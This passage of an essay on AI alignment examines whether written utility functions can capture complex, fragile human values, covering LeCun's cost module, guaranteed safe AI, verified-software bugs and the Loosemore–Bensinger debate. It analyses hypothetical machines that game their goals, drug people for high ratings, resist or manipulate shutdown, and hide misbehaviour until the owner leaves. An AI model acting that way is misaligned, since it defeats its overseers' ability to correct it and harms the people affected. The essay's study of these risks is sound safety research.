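Suppose the principle is to maximise human pleasure. Bostrom's electrodes would satisfy it, and using brain science to define pleasure would not rule out something similar. According to research that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, certain brain regions add a "pleasure gloss" to otherwise neutral sensations. A powerful machine could therefore add as much gloss as possible to one experience that is easy to provide, such as lying still on the ground. If the definition covers any reward signal, in a brain or a computer, the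 machine could instead build trillions of tiny minds and turn each one's signal up to the highest number it can hold. Minimising human suffering also fails as a principle, because a machine could satisfy it by killing everyone painlessly.

Satisfying people's desires seems more promising, since it lets people decide what is good for them. But a person's preferences can contradict one another, and different people's desires can conflict, so no world satisfies all of them as they stand. The machine could score higher by rewiring everyone to want only to lie on the ground, and then letting them do it. "Satisfy people's desires" doesn't include the condition that the machine should leave those desires alone. That condition would also be difficult to add, because people change one another's desires all the time by teaching and persuading, and they accept some of this influence.

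These examples count against particular short goals but do not show that every short goal would fail. Muehlhauser and Helm say they cannot show that every moral theory would fail. The genie is also an extreme case because its power and permanence make every omission matter, which would not be true of a household robot.

Muehlhauser and Helm also draw on psychology to argue that people do not know their own values very well. In one experiment, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the men to explain their choice, but sometimes swapped it for the other one by sleight of hand. Very few men noticed the swap, and the rest gave reasons for preferring the face they had just rejected, such as liking her smile when the woman they had picked looked solemn.

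Little was at stake in that choice, and people who are bad at explaining why they like a face may still recognise a terrible future. But the experiment is a warning for anyone who writes a goal by asking people what they want. It is less direct evidence that values are complex, because values that are hard to report could have a short description. Muehlhauser and Helm even suggest that people's values might become simpler if people had more information and thought their values through, since many present desires are accidents of evolution and culture. That would weaken the complexity thesis for the values people would reach on reflection, but not for the values they have now.

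### Does the genome set a limit?

One counter-argument from biology is that inborn values cannot be very complex because they have to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each takes one of four forms and so carries 2 bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. Most of this DNA does not code for proteins, and many genes have little to do with what people care about.

The size of the genome limits how much information inborn values can contain, but the limit is high. If only 1% of the genome shaped people's values, that part would still hold 7.5 megabytes, or about 2,500 pages at 3,000 characters a page. The limit means that inborn values are not inexhaustible, but it gives little reason to think they would fit on one page.

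The genome is also a poor substitute for a written goal, because it guides the growth of a brain but does not list what that brain will approve of. Learning that from the genome would require simulating a person's growth, much as Arbital's impractical program would have to simulate evolution.

The argument is weakest for values that people learn. Two babies with very similar genes, raised in different societies, may grow up to disagree about whether parents should choose a daughter's husband, or which animals it is wrong to eat. The genome cannot account for that difference, but V includes it, because V is the score that people would now give outcomes, with everything their upbringing has taught them.

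Culture can supply a lot of information. A child who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 20 years takes in 146 million words, or nearly 900 megabytes of plain text, which is more than the whole genome contains. Most of it is repetition, and only a small part concerns what is good or bad, so the amount that shapes a person's values must be much smaller, but it is not limited by the size of the genome.

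Even if people learn values through simple inborn rules, as a defender of the genome argument could reply, those rules would produce an adult's values only when combined with the adult's experience. A full description of the values can therefore be as long as the descriptions of the genome and that experience together, plus a fixed amount for the process that combines them. The genome argument limits only the length of the genome's description.

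The complexity thesis seems likely to be true of the values people have now. People can find counterexamples to every short description proposed so far within a few minutes, and both biology and culture could have produced values that need a long one. It is much less clear how long a complete description would be.

### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky set out the fragility thesis, which is that any future not shaped by detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". His main example is a mind that has almost all of human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing repeatedly. Such a mind would find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time.

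One objection is that any intelligent machine would need something like boredom, because a machine that never tried anything new would miss better options. Yudkowsky answers that an efficient machine explores only as long as exploring is worthwhile, and then spends most of its time on the best option it has found.

For example, suppose a machine has a million days to fill with one experience each. Each new experience is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 points, and the machine can repeat any experience it has already tried. If the best so far is worth b, trying a new one instead of repeating the best loses about 50 points that day, because a new experience is worth 50 on average and b is soon close to 100. But doing so also raises the expected value of each later day by (100 − b)² ÷ 200. With close to a million days left, the gain outweighs the loss until b reaches about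 99.9. Only one experience in a thousand is that good, so the machine needs about 1,000 tries to find one. It then repeats that experience for the remaining 999,000 days.

The objection is right in the sense that the machine does explore. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2011 paper said that efficient optimisers "do exhibit boredom" when much of their search space is unexplored. But this boredom ends once the optimiser has explored enough, whereas people want some novelty for its own sake.

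Adding "boredom" to the goal would require defining it, and *In Praise of Boredom* shows why a simple definition would fail. People do not mind living under the same laws of physics every day, but they would mind playing the same level of *Super Mario Brothers* for ever, even if the colour of the pixels changed slightly each time. A rule against exact repetition would therefore allow a future that people would find almost as bad as one with exact repetition.

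*Value is Fragile* gives two further cases. In one, a mind values the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, so it feels as if it has made a great discovery or helped a friend without having done either. In the other, a mind values everything people do except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he is not sure the second case is possible.

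Yudkowsky does not claim that every omission would be so disastrous, only that more than one would be. This is a modest claim about the number of critical parts, but it assumes extreme harm from omitting any of them. The boredom case supports it well if a replayed experience adds nothing after the first time. Someone who thinks a billion happy days are worth having even if they are all the same will judge that future dull but far from worthless. The essay does not argue for its view of repetition in any detail. Yudkowsky says the full defence draws on about 75% of his earlier posts.

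### Faces without noses

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) questions whether these examples apply to AI. Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of value, so they are weak evidence about smaller errors, which she thinks are more relevant to a system trained on a lot of data to imitate something. By the same reasoning, one could call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks normal. Yet image generators that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose, even though nobody gave them a list of features to include.

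This is a good objection to using the boredom example as a prediction about learned values, but a much weaker defense of goals that people write by hand. If someone forgets to write a term, its weight is exactly zero, which is the kind of error Yudkowsky describes. A designer who lists the parts of a face from memory could well forget the eyelashes, and they would then be missing from the written goal.

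Producing a typical face also differs from producing the one that scores highest. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares sorting pictures of cats with making the most cat-like picture possible. A classifier whose concept of a cat is slightly odd can still sort nearly all ordinary photographs correctly, but a search for the highest-scoring picture is more likely to find one on which the classifier's concept and the human one differ. Grace's generators imitate ordinary faces, so their success is limited evidence about what happens when a machine maximises a learned goal.

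Yudkowsky has since moved away from the near misses that Grace questions. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that current technology is too poor to produce an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not about music or freedom. He expects training to get some terms roughly right on familiar cases, but he expects the outcomes that score highest under those terms to be quite different from what the designers hoped for. The problem can therefore arise even when no term is missing, if a machine optimizes a term so strongly that it becomes wrong.

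Grace also points out that people's values differ, so a person must be able to tolerate some range of values. In his notes on fragility, Carlsmith adds that the usual theoretical arguments would also apply to slight differences between people. If they are sound, a future that perfectly satisfied your neighbour might be nearly worthless to you. One can accept this and worry about powerful people as well as AIs, or one can say that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from one another. The second answer is plausible, but it makes the danger depend on the size of the difference, so "slightly wrong" is too vague to show that a goal would lead to disaster.

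### Rules that nobody maximises

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. In a later essay on how human-like a safe AI's motivations need to be, Carlsmith grants that if an AI's long-term goals are not exactly right and it optimises for them extremely hard, the result will be roughly worthless by human standards.

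He objects that designers should not try to build such an AI. He would prefer one that follows instructions and refuses to do certain things, such as lying or resisting shutdown. He imagines two AIs that behave honestly in training. One cares about honesty and the other about a slightly different concept, "schmonesty". They would disagree about some unusual cases, as two honest people might, but the second AI is dangerous only if they disagree in a case where the wrong choice leads to catastrophe. A rule such as not lying mainly filters out actions. The AI does not have to find the most honest action possible, so it has less reason to seek out extreme cases of honesty.

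Carlsmith thinks that no one has yet made a good argument that this kind of motivation is fragile, but he describes ways it could fail. Some AIs will have long-term tasks, such as making money over ten years, and one that is not allowed to lie could look for another harmful method that the rule does not cover. The patches in the Outcome Pump story failed in a similar way. If the rule has too little weight, the task may override it, and if it has too much, the AI may become too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith is more hopeful where an AI has few opportunities to do serious harm, but he still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motivations in machines smarter than people.

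A readable utility function is often closer to the case where he accepts fragility. It scores outcomes, and the machine searches for the plan that scores highest. A designer could still limit how far ahead the machine looks, or exclude certain actions before it ranks the rest, and people could read those limits too. These measures would reduce the harm from an error in the goal, as long as the excluded actions cover the harmful plans the machine can find.

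### What this means for a reader

If the complexity thesis is true, any one-page attempt to write down everything people value must leave a lot out, and a reader can infer this from its length before finding a specific omission. This is another reason to reject the strong form of the old reply, that reading the goal gives no information about whether it conflicts with V.

A complete written goal would be too long to check fully. At 40 lines a page, a 2,500-page goal would contain 100,000 lines, which can form about 5 billion pairs. One person could read the whole text in a few weeks or months, but could not check how each line affects every other.

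A commenter on Arbital doubts that the exact length of a specification of human values matters much, arguing that even if everyone were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, they would not be ready to commit irrevocably to one definition of that goal. A respondent says that complexity still matters if small tasks need long specifications. For example, it might be hard to have a machine paint every car pink without also filling galaxies with pink cars.

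If value is fragile, a goal with nine of the ten important terms may not deliver nine tenths of the value. The loss depends on which term is missing and how the machine can affect it, as with the electricity and the state of the floor in the dust example.

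## The case that readable goals can be checked and corrected

Defenders of readable goals can accept that human values are complex and fragile, because many machines do not need a full description of them. A thermostat's goal leaves out friendship, freedom and justice without harming anyone. For a more powerful machine, designers could write down one task and a few things it must never do. Defenders claim that people can check such a short goal and correct it if it turns out to be wrong.

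### What people can do with a written goal

People who have read the utility function a planner searches with have much less reason to wonder what the planner is pursuing than people had with the trained network in the maze. The function is also easier to repair. If an engineer replaces "grams of dust collected" with "minutes the floor is clean", the planner will use the new line the next time it runs. A neural network would need more training and might learn something other than what the new reward describes.

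Designers can also find out which plans score highest under a goal by running the search in a simulation before the machine controls anything. This partly answers Yudkowsky's explanation of why people miss bad plans, because the search produces the plan and people only have to recognise that it is bad. A simulation of a dust collector would turn up the plan of emptying its bin onto the floor, and any owner would object. But the test misses the problem if the simulated bin doesn't open, or if the real machine searches more thoroughly than the simulated one did.

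Outsiders can also help check and correct readable goals. A pedestrians' group that dislikes how a self-driving car trades delay against collision risk can point to the line that sets the trade-off and propose another number. If the trade-off were spread across a neural network's weights, the group would first have to infer it from how the car drives.

### LeCun's cost module

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a design for agents driven by "intrinsic objectives", in which much of the system is learned but the basic goal is not. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how an action would change it. A cost module then gives each state a single number for the agent's "discomfort", and an actor looks for actions that keep this number low.

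LeCun's lecture slides from April 2022 set out the planning step. The agent starts from the state s[0] and considers a sequence of actions a[0], a[1], …, a[T−1]. The world model predicts each following state, and the cost module scores every state on the way:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

total cost = C(s[0]) + C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. All the cost terms are differentiable, so if the world model is too, the system can calculate how a small change in any action would alter the total and adjust the whole sequence to reduce it. Minimising this cost is the same as maximising a utility function equal to the negative of the cost.

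The cost module consists of an intrinsic cost, which engineers write and training cannot change, and a critic, which is trained to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests that a robot's intrinsic cost could include terms for excessive force, dangerous heat and a low battery. Other terms would reward the robot for standing up, exploring new situations, keeping people company and receiving praise, or make human pain unpleasant to it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists the violation of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the costs, so the design can include prohibitions.

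LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent cannot drift towards bad behaviour. Engineers could presumably still revise it between versions of the machine, and they would have to do so to correct the goal.

However, only part of this system is readable. The critic is a trained network, and an error in it could make the system underestimate a plan's cost. The slides also describe a faster mode in which the system trains a policy network on its best plans, and this network can then choose actions without planning. While the policy network is in control, the system does not use the written cost to search for actions, so it is again uncertain what the network has learned to do.

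### Byrnes's criticism

LeCun has since promoted the approach under the name objective-driven AI, and says it would make machines controllable and steerable. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, disputes this in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He argues that some of the terms LeCun suggests would make a capable machine harder to control, and that the terms meant to make it kind would probably fail.

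He objects first to hunger, pain and curiosity. Suppose that hunger means a low battery, and that the machine predicts people might not recharge it. Any plan that secures its power supply then lowers its expected cost, whether the machine charms its owners or arranges to recharge without their permission. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives, since people might cause the machine pain or fail to satisfy its curiosity.

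Byrnes thinks deleting the three terms would not be enough. The machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and even an ordinary aim such as designing a better solar cell gives it a reason to gain resources and avoid interference. He says people who feel hunger, pain and curiosity can still make good colleagues because they have other motives, including kindness for its own sake, and that a machine would have those motives only if someone built them in.

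LeCun's paper describes the kind motives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how engineers would implement them. In his version, workers watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether people nearby are feeling joy and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes then imagines the robot strapping people into beds and keeping them on morphine and heroin until they are delirious and praise it endlessly. This scene could earn the best possible rating on all five questions, which cover company, interaction, joy, praise and pain.

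The robot might not choose this plan, but its planner would tend to find inputs on which the frozen network is wrong, just as a search for the most cat-like picture would. In a milder example, the robot edits films of happy people and finds that adding a strange texture sharply raises the network's score. The critic can also misjudge plans unlike any it has seen, and the planner's search would tend to find those plans too.

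Byrnes's criticism partly supports the case for readable goals. He found the problem with hunger and pain by reading a few sentences of a proposal, without a machine to test, as defenders of readable goals hope outsiders will do. His objection to the kindness terms concerns a goal that is only partly readable. Anyone can inspect the weight on "a human is in pain", but a network decides when the phrase applies.

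One commenter objected that the cost module would receive the world model's internal description of a scene instead of raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the frozen network's errors less severe, but people would find the descriptions harder to label. He was also unsure how a fixed module could keep reading descriptions that change as the world model learns.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a longer reply to Byrnes's objections, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might address them. It also proposes that people and machines continually align with one another on scientific theories, including those of ethics and psychology. That may be a sensible safeguard, but it requires much more than having engineers write a fixed cost function once.

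LeCun treats AI safety as an engineering problem, like the safety of cars or aircraft, which suggests that the details can wait until there is something to engineer. Byrnes thinks the order matters more for AI, because researchers who finish every other part first could end up with a recipe for a powerful machine and no cost function that makes it safe. But he doesn't think the function has to be enormous, and in the comments under his essay he guesses that the human brain's equivalent would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps the low thousands. Nobody yet knows how to write the function, but engineers could read one of that length.

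### Guaranteed safe AI

A second programme adds a proof to the written goal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, co-authored by David Dalrymple, Stuart Russell and many others, calls a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Russell has doubts about written objectives, and the paper's reasons to fear advanced AI include the difficulty of writing a specification without leaving a large gap between what people specify and what they intend.

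An insulin pump can show how the three parts work together. The world model describes how insulin, meals and exercise change a patient's blood sugar. The safety specification sets a limit, here an invented one:

P(blood sugar falls dangerously low on a given day) ≤ 1 in 100,000

The verifier must show that the pump's controller stays within this limit in every situation the world model covers. At best, it proves that a violation cannot happen. It may instead prove an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or estimate that bound with accuracy that improves with more computing time. The paper also calls for a world model that covers every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much.

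The argument for this effort is that test results are reliable only under conditions similar to those tested. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles on similar roads. That estimate may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

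A safety specification only separates acceptable from unacceptable, so it gives the machine no reason to push anything to an extreme, whereas minimising LeCun's cost function might. But a machine with a safety specification may also have another goal that gives it such a reason.

Some specifications are much harder to write than the one for the pump. To forbid an AI from harming people, designers need formal definitions of harm and causation, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that neither is easy to formalise in general. It suggests using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, and says that society should ideally decide which risks are acceptable through collective deliberation.

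### ARIA changes course

ARIA's research programme was originally more ambitious than it is now. In early 2024, it aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025 ARIA dropped plans to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the skills needed anyway. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and other infrastructure that now sends its signals over the internet.

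The revised *Safeguarded AI* programme thesis of May 2026 moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in the thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will concentrate on cybersecurity first and is due to end in late 2027.

This is a retreat from governing powerful AI in general, though probably a wise one for testing the method. A firewall's designers have to specify which messages may pass, which is much easier than defining harm. Ammann also expects machines to do more of the proving, so trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools that help people find out what stakeholders want, and tools that show auditors edge cases and hidden assumptions. Automation will make it easier to prove that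 a system meets its specification, but someone will still have to decide whether the specification is good.

### The empty list

A system can pass verification perfectly and still fail validation, as a program that sorts numbers shows.

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it. Given 7, 3 and 5, a normal program returns 3, 5 and 7. A program that always returns an empty list also meets the specification, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. A verifier could correctly prove that this second program meets the specification for every possible input.

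The missing condition is that each number must appear in the output exactly as often as in the input. With that added, every list of numbers has only one correct output, and nobody has to describe human values to specify it. Someone who sorts customers by age may also want people of the same age to stay in their original order, but one more condition can require that.

The insulin pump's specification has a more dangerous version of the same gap. It sets only a lower limit on blood sugar, so a pump that never delivers insulin might pass. A doctor would notice at once and add an upper limit. Validation is often possible this way, but it depends on medical knowledge that is not in the proof.

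### Bugs in verified systems

Some evidence comes from software that researchers had already proved correct. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each spreads data over several servers that have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or machines crash. The team found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it under simulated faults.

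Eleven of the bugs were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer. Verdi's code, for example, relied on each client request arriving in one piece, and its server crashed when only part of one came through. In the terms of guaranteed safe AI, the world model was wrong. Three more bugs were in the verification tools. One of these caused IronFleet's tools to report that any program had passed, even one containing a plainly false statement.

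The remaining two cases most resemble the empty list. In the first, IronFleet's servers contained code to recognise duplicate requests, so that a client who asked once to add 1 to a counter would not add 2, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the damaged program still passed verification. The second was in a small photo-sharing program supplied with Chapar. A check was meant to confirm that a photo had arrived with the post announcing it, but it tested the post instead of the photo and so could never fail.

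IronFleet's developers did not accept that their specification had a bug. They said they knew about the omission, that their understanding of the consistency guarantee did not cover duplicates, and that the application could handle them. Because the specification was readable, outsiders could raise a precise objection, but the two sides still disagreed about what users needed from it. The developers eventually added a comment to the source code describing the omission.

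In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, the rules by which servers reach agreement. Reports from one year on four unverified systems described 12 such bugs. The comparison is rough, since the unverified systems were larger and in everyday use, and the three verified systems, all research prototypes, are a small sample. Still, the proofs seem to have worked very well on the parts they covered.

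Fonseca and colleagues also tried two ways of testing a specification. One is to damage the program deliberately and check whether it still passes verification. Their tool disabled pieces of IronFleet's code at random until it found changes that removed the protection against duplicates and still passed. This took an average of 18 attempts for one function and 8,015 for another. The other way is to prove what a specification allows. They combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that one operation could leave the counter in any state.

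Designers could test a utility function by spoiling a good plan and checking whether the score falls. If the dust collector empties its bin onto the floor and cleans up again, its score rises. If the mother is dropped from a window, the Outcome Pump's score stays the same. A computer can try thousands of such changes that no designer would think of. People would still have to decide which changes matter, and a program can only try changes that its model of the world contains.

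### One full cauldron

The limited-task argument is the defenders' best answer to the complexity of value, so it needs a test on a task that looks limited. Nate Soares (2017), then head of MIRI, supplies one in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom floods the workshop. Soares supposes that Mickey programs the broom to look for actions with a high expected score under this function:

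U = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

Yudkowsky used the same function in an earlier talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, and remarked on how harmless it seems. It concerns a single cauldron, can never exceed 1, and doesn't increase with extra water.

As in Bostrom's example of making a limited number of paperclips, the machine can never completely rule out failure. There might be a slow leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. The broom's expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. If that probability is 99.9%, another bucket that halves the remaining doubt raises the score from 0.9990 to 0.9995. The broom has no reason to stop, since U counts nothing else.

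Soares contrasts this with a function for what Mickey cares about, which subtracts 10 if the workshop floods and 1,000,000 if someone gets killed, adds 0.2 if the result is funny, and includes "a whole lot more". We can easily calculate the effect of the flood term alone if we invent some probabilities.

| Extra buckets | Chance the cauldron is full | Chance of a flood | Expected U | Expected score with the flood term |
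|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0% | 0.9990 | 0.9990 |
| 1 | 99.95% | 1% | 0.9995 | 0.8995 |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 60% | 0.999999 | −5.0 |

Under U, the best plan is to add ten extra buckets. If U also included a small penalty for each bucket, the broom would stop as soon as the cauldron looked full. A penalty of 0.001 would be enough, because the next bucket adds only 0.0005. The broom therefore keeps adding buckets only because U includes no penalties, and a designer who knows this can prevent it by adding one line.

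Each added term needs its own specification, though. The bucket penalty applies only to buckets, so a broom that opens a sluice gate avoids it. The designer could penalize the use of energy or money instead, but would have to set a sensible rate. If filling the cauldron takes 20 buckets and the penalty is 0.06 per bucket, the total penalty is 1.2, and the best plan is to leave the cauldron empty. The designer must also define how much water makes a flood and whose floor counts. If the flood penalty covers only the workshop, a plan that drains the excess into a neighbour's cellar avoids it.

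The term for deaths is harder still. If it covers anyone's death from any cause, the broom could score better by preventing deaths unrelated to the cauldron, perhaps by taking control of people's lives. Soares makes a similar complaint about Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not allow a human to come to harm through inaction. If the term covers only deaths that the broom causes, the designer again has to define causation.

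Soares also names three more general limits that researchers have tried to define. Mild optimisation means not trying too hard, and needs a rule for when a result is good enough. Conservatism means avoiding absurd strategies, and needs a way to tell an absurd plan from an unusual but sensible one. An impact measure penalises large unexpected side effects, and needs a baseline for comparison and a list or measure of the changes that count. Ammann's thesis, for example, suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to a baseline of doing nothing.

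A limited goal can still be a good idea. Soares recommends starting with limited tasks instead of trying to "solve" all of morality, and a broom whose utility function has imperfect terms for floods and deaths is far safer than one with neither. But the number of terms needed depends on what the machine can affect, and is hard to judge from a short description of the task. A broom that can only carry water across one room may need two or three. If it could also hire people and write software, it would need many more to fill the same cauldron safely.

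### Keeping the power to correct

Rewriting a goal also requires a machine that allows it. In *Fantasia*, Mickey tries to stop the broom and fails. Soares thinks this is realistic for a machine that is good enough at predicting events, because the broom is less likely to fill the cauldron if people switch it off. Plans that prevent people from switching it off therefore score higher under U.

The obvious fix is to give the broom 1 point for a full cauldron while a suspend button is off, and 1 point for being suspended once the button is on. The designer must then define "suspended" so that the broom doesn't qualify if a second broom continues the work. Even with a perfect definition, the broom has an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed. It does better by getting someone to press the button if suspension is easier to achieve than a full cauldron, and by preventing anyone from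 pressing it if filling the cauldron is easier.

Soares describes a correction that removes this stake. Suppose the best filling plan has an expected score of 0.999 and the best suspension plan has a score of 1. The designer subtracts 0.001 from every score the broom earns while the button is on. The best available score is now 0.999 either way, so the broom gains nothing by interfering. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, so it would accept a software update that deletes the button, or build helpers that ignore it. In 2017 Soares knew of no method that let operators switch between the two goals, gave the machine no reason to influence the switch, and gave it a reason to keep the switch working.

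Designers can avoid some of this by limiting what the machine models, another option that Soares mentions. A broom whose world model contains only water, buckets and a cauldron cannot plan around a button, because the model doesn't include one. That would suit a broom or a vacuum cleaner, but a machine that manages a company's staff or maintains its software has to model people and computers to do its job, including the people who can rewrite its goal.

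## Whether an AI that understands people fills in what the goal omits

A machine that can manage a company's staff must know a lot about people, including that someone who asks for a full cauldron doesn't want a flooded workshop. If it knows that, perhaps designers can write a short goal and let the machine fill in the rest. Several philosophers and AI researchers argued this about machines that did not yet exist. Since 2023, others have made a similar case for language models, which anyone can query.

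### The nanny that should know better

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacks stories in which a brilliant machine fulfils its goal in a way that no sane person would want. In one, from a MIRI publication, a superintelligence told to maximise human happiness rewires people's brains to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore replies that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine superintelligent when it does the same. Hibbard had made a similar complaint in 2006, after Yudkowsky suggested that a machine trained to promote smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that this machine would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

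Loosemore blames a type of design he calls Canonical Logical AI. Its symbols correspond fairly transparently to things in the world, its goals are written in those symbols, and an expected utility function ranks the possible states of the world. He thinks people who tell these stories assume that such a machine treats its conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. But any capable machine would know that it makes mistakes. Its abstract concepts have vague edges, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short, so a slightly longer search might have reached a different conclusion.

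Suppose the programmers tell the nanny that its plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip results from a design error and conflicts with their intentions. The story works only if the nanny replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore thinks it is contradictory for a machine to know it is fallible and act as if it were not. He expects the machine to notice this and redesign itself to be safe. In a version of the essay for a web forum, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says only that the new design would be less unstable and "(probably) safer".

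Loosemore's argument conflates errors of belief with errors in the goal. If a machine is wrong about what a plan will do, evidence can correct it. But the nanny may have predicted the effects of the drip perfectly. The programmers made the mistake when they specified the goal. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum reply to Loosemore, makes this point on Yudkowsky's behalf. Yudkowsky expects the machine to listen to the protests and understand that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake, but to carry on because nobody programmed it to want what they want.

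Loosemore has a better case when the goal leaves a term undefined. If the machine must maximise "happiness" and is unsure whether drugged bliss counts, its programmers' horror is evidence about what the word means, and the machine would be reasoning badly if it ignored them. But if the designers have defined happiness as activity in certain brain regions, their protests don't change what the goal means. The same is true of a strictly readable utility function, because its designers have defined every term.

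### Knowing what the owner wants

Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the best-known answer in 2013, replying to an earlier statement of Loosemore's view. He imagines summoning a superintelligence and wishing for his values to be fulfilled, with disastrous results. He concludes that the superintelligence understood him perfectly but did not have the goal of doing what he meant. He rejects the explanations that it was too stupid to understand the wish, too weak to grant it or full of hatred for him.

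MIRI's researchers have drawn a parallel with people, who do not come to abhor contraceptives when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. They understand the process that shaped them but still want the same things as before.

Suppose the dust collector knows exactly how much its owner hates to see it empty its bin onto the floor. Its utility function still counts grams of dust, so the ten-pass plan still scores 500 and a single pass 50. The owner's feelings matter only if they affect how much dust the machine can collect. Say the owner is home for the first four hours of the shift, and there is a 95% chance that they will switch the machine off for the day when it first empties its bin.

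- If the machine starts on the ten-pass plan at once, it can expect 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 500 = 72.5 g.
- If it cleans once, waits for the owner to leave and then empties its bin and cleans again five times, it collects 300 g.

The second plan scores higher under U, and only a machine that understands its owner would find it. In this case, understanding V better makes the machine harder to catch.

Bensinger accepts that telling the machine to "do what we mean" could connect its knowledge to its goal, but denies that this is a shortcut. Programmers have to write the instruction as code before the machine is clever enough to interpret it, and they cannot ask the finished superintelligence how to write its first version. If they found code that made a machine reliably care about their intentions, they would have solved the original problem.

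Bensinger also suspected that teaching a machine the meaning of human sentences might be harder than teaching it human preferences. That now looks wrong, since language models learned to interpret ordinary instructions from large amounts of text, without anyone first working out a theory of meaning. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues later conceded that neither of them had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. The main argument still holds, because it never depended on machines being bad at language. However well a machine understands an intention, that understanding changes which plan scores highest only if it is part of the goal.

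Loosemore proposes adding what he calls checking code, which would compare the motivation code with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky thinks this would be an extremely good idea but warns that if the machine's goal is to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code, the best way to achieve it may be to rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check with its programmers would rewire their brains before asking them. His question is fair if the rule is something like "take no action until the programmers have said yes", which gives the machine nothing to maximise. Someone would still have to define what counts as an action and as a properly informed yes, since a nanny AI could describe its dopamine drip as a programme of continuous wellbeing. The check would probably make the machine safer, but its written rules could also leave something out.

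Loosemore favours a design he calls a swarm relaxation intelligence, in which huge numbers of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Many elements have no clear meaning of their own, and explicitly calculating utility is not central to the design. Loosemore expects such a system to take far more context into account than a logical one. He adds that nobody has built a logical AI with general human-level abilities, while about seven billion people are already swarm intelligences.

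The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people also pursue goals that others consider monstrous. A more important problem for readable goals is that Loosemore gets his sensible machine by giving up the explicit utility function. If he is right, designers who want a machine with common sense should not write its goal out in one place for people to inspect.

### Two senses of intelligence

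In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) put a related doubt in logical form. They identify two premises in the usual argument that AI threatens humanity. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

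Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". The premise about control requires general intelligence, meaning the full range of human abilities and more, while the orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

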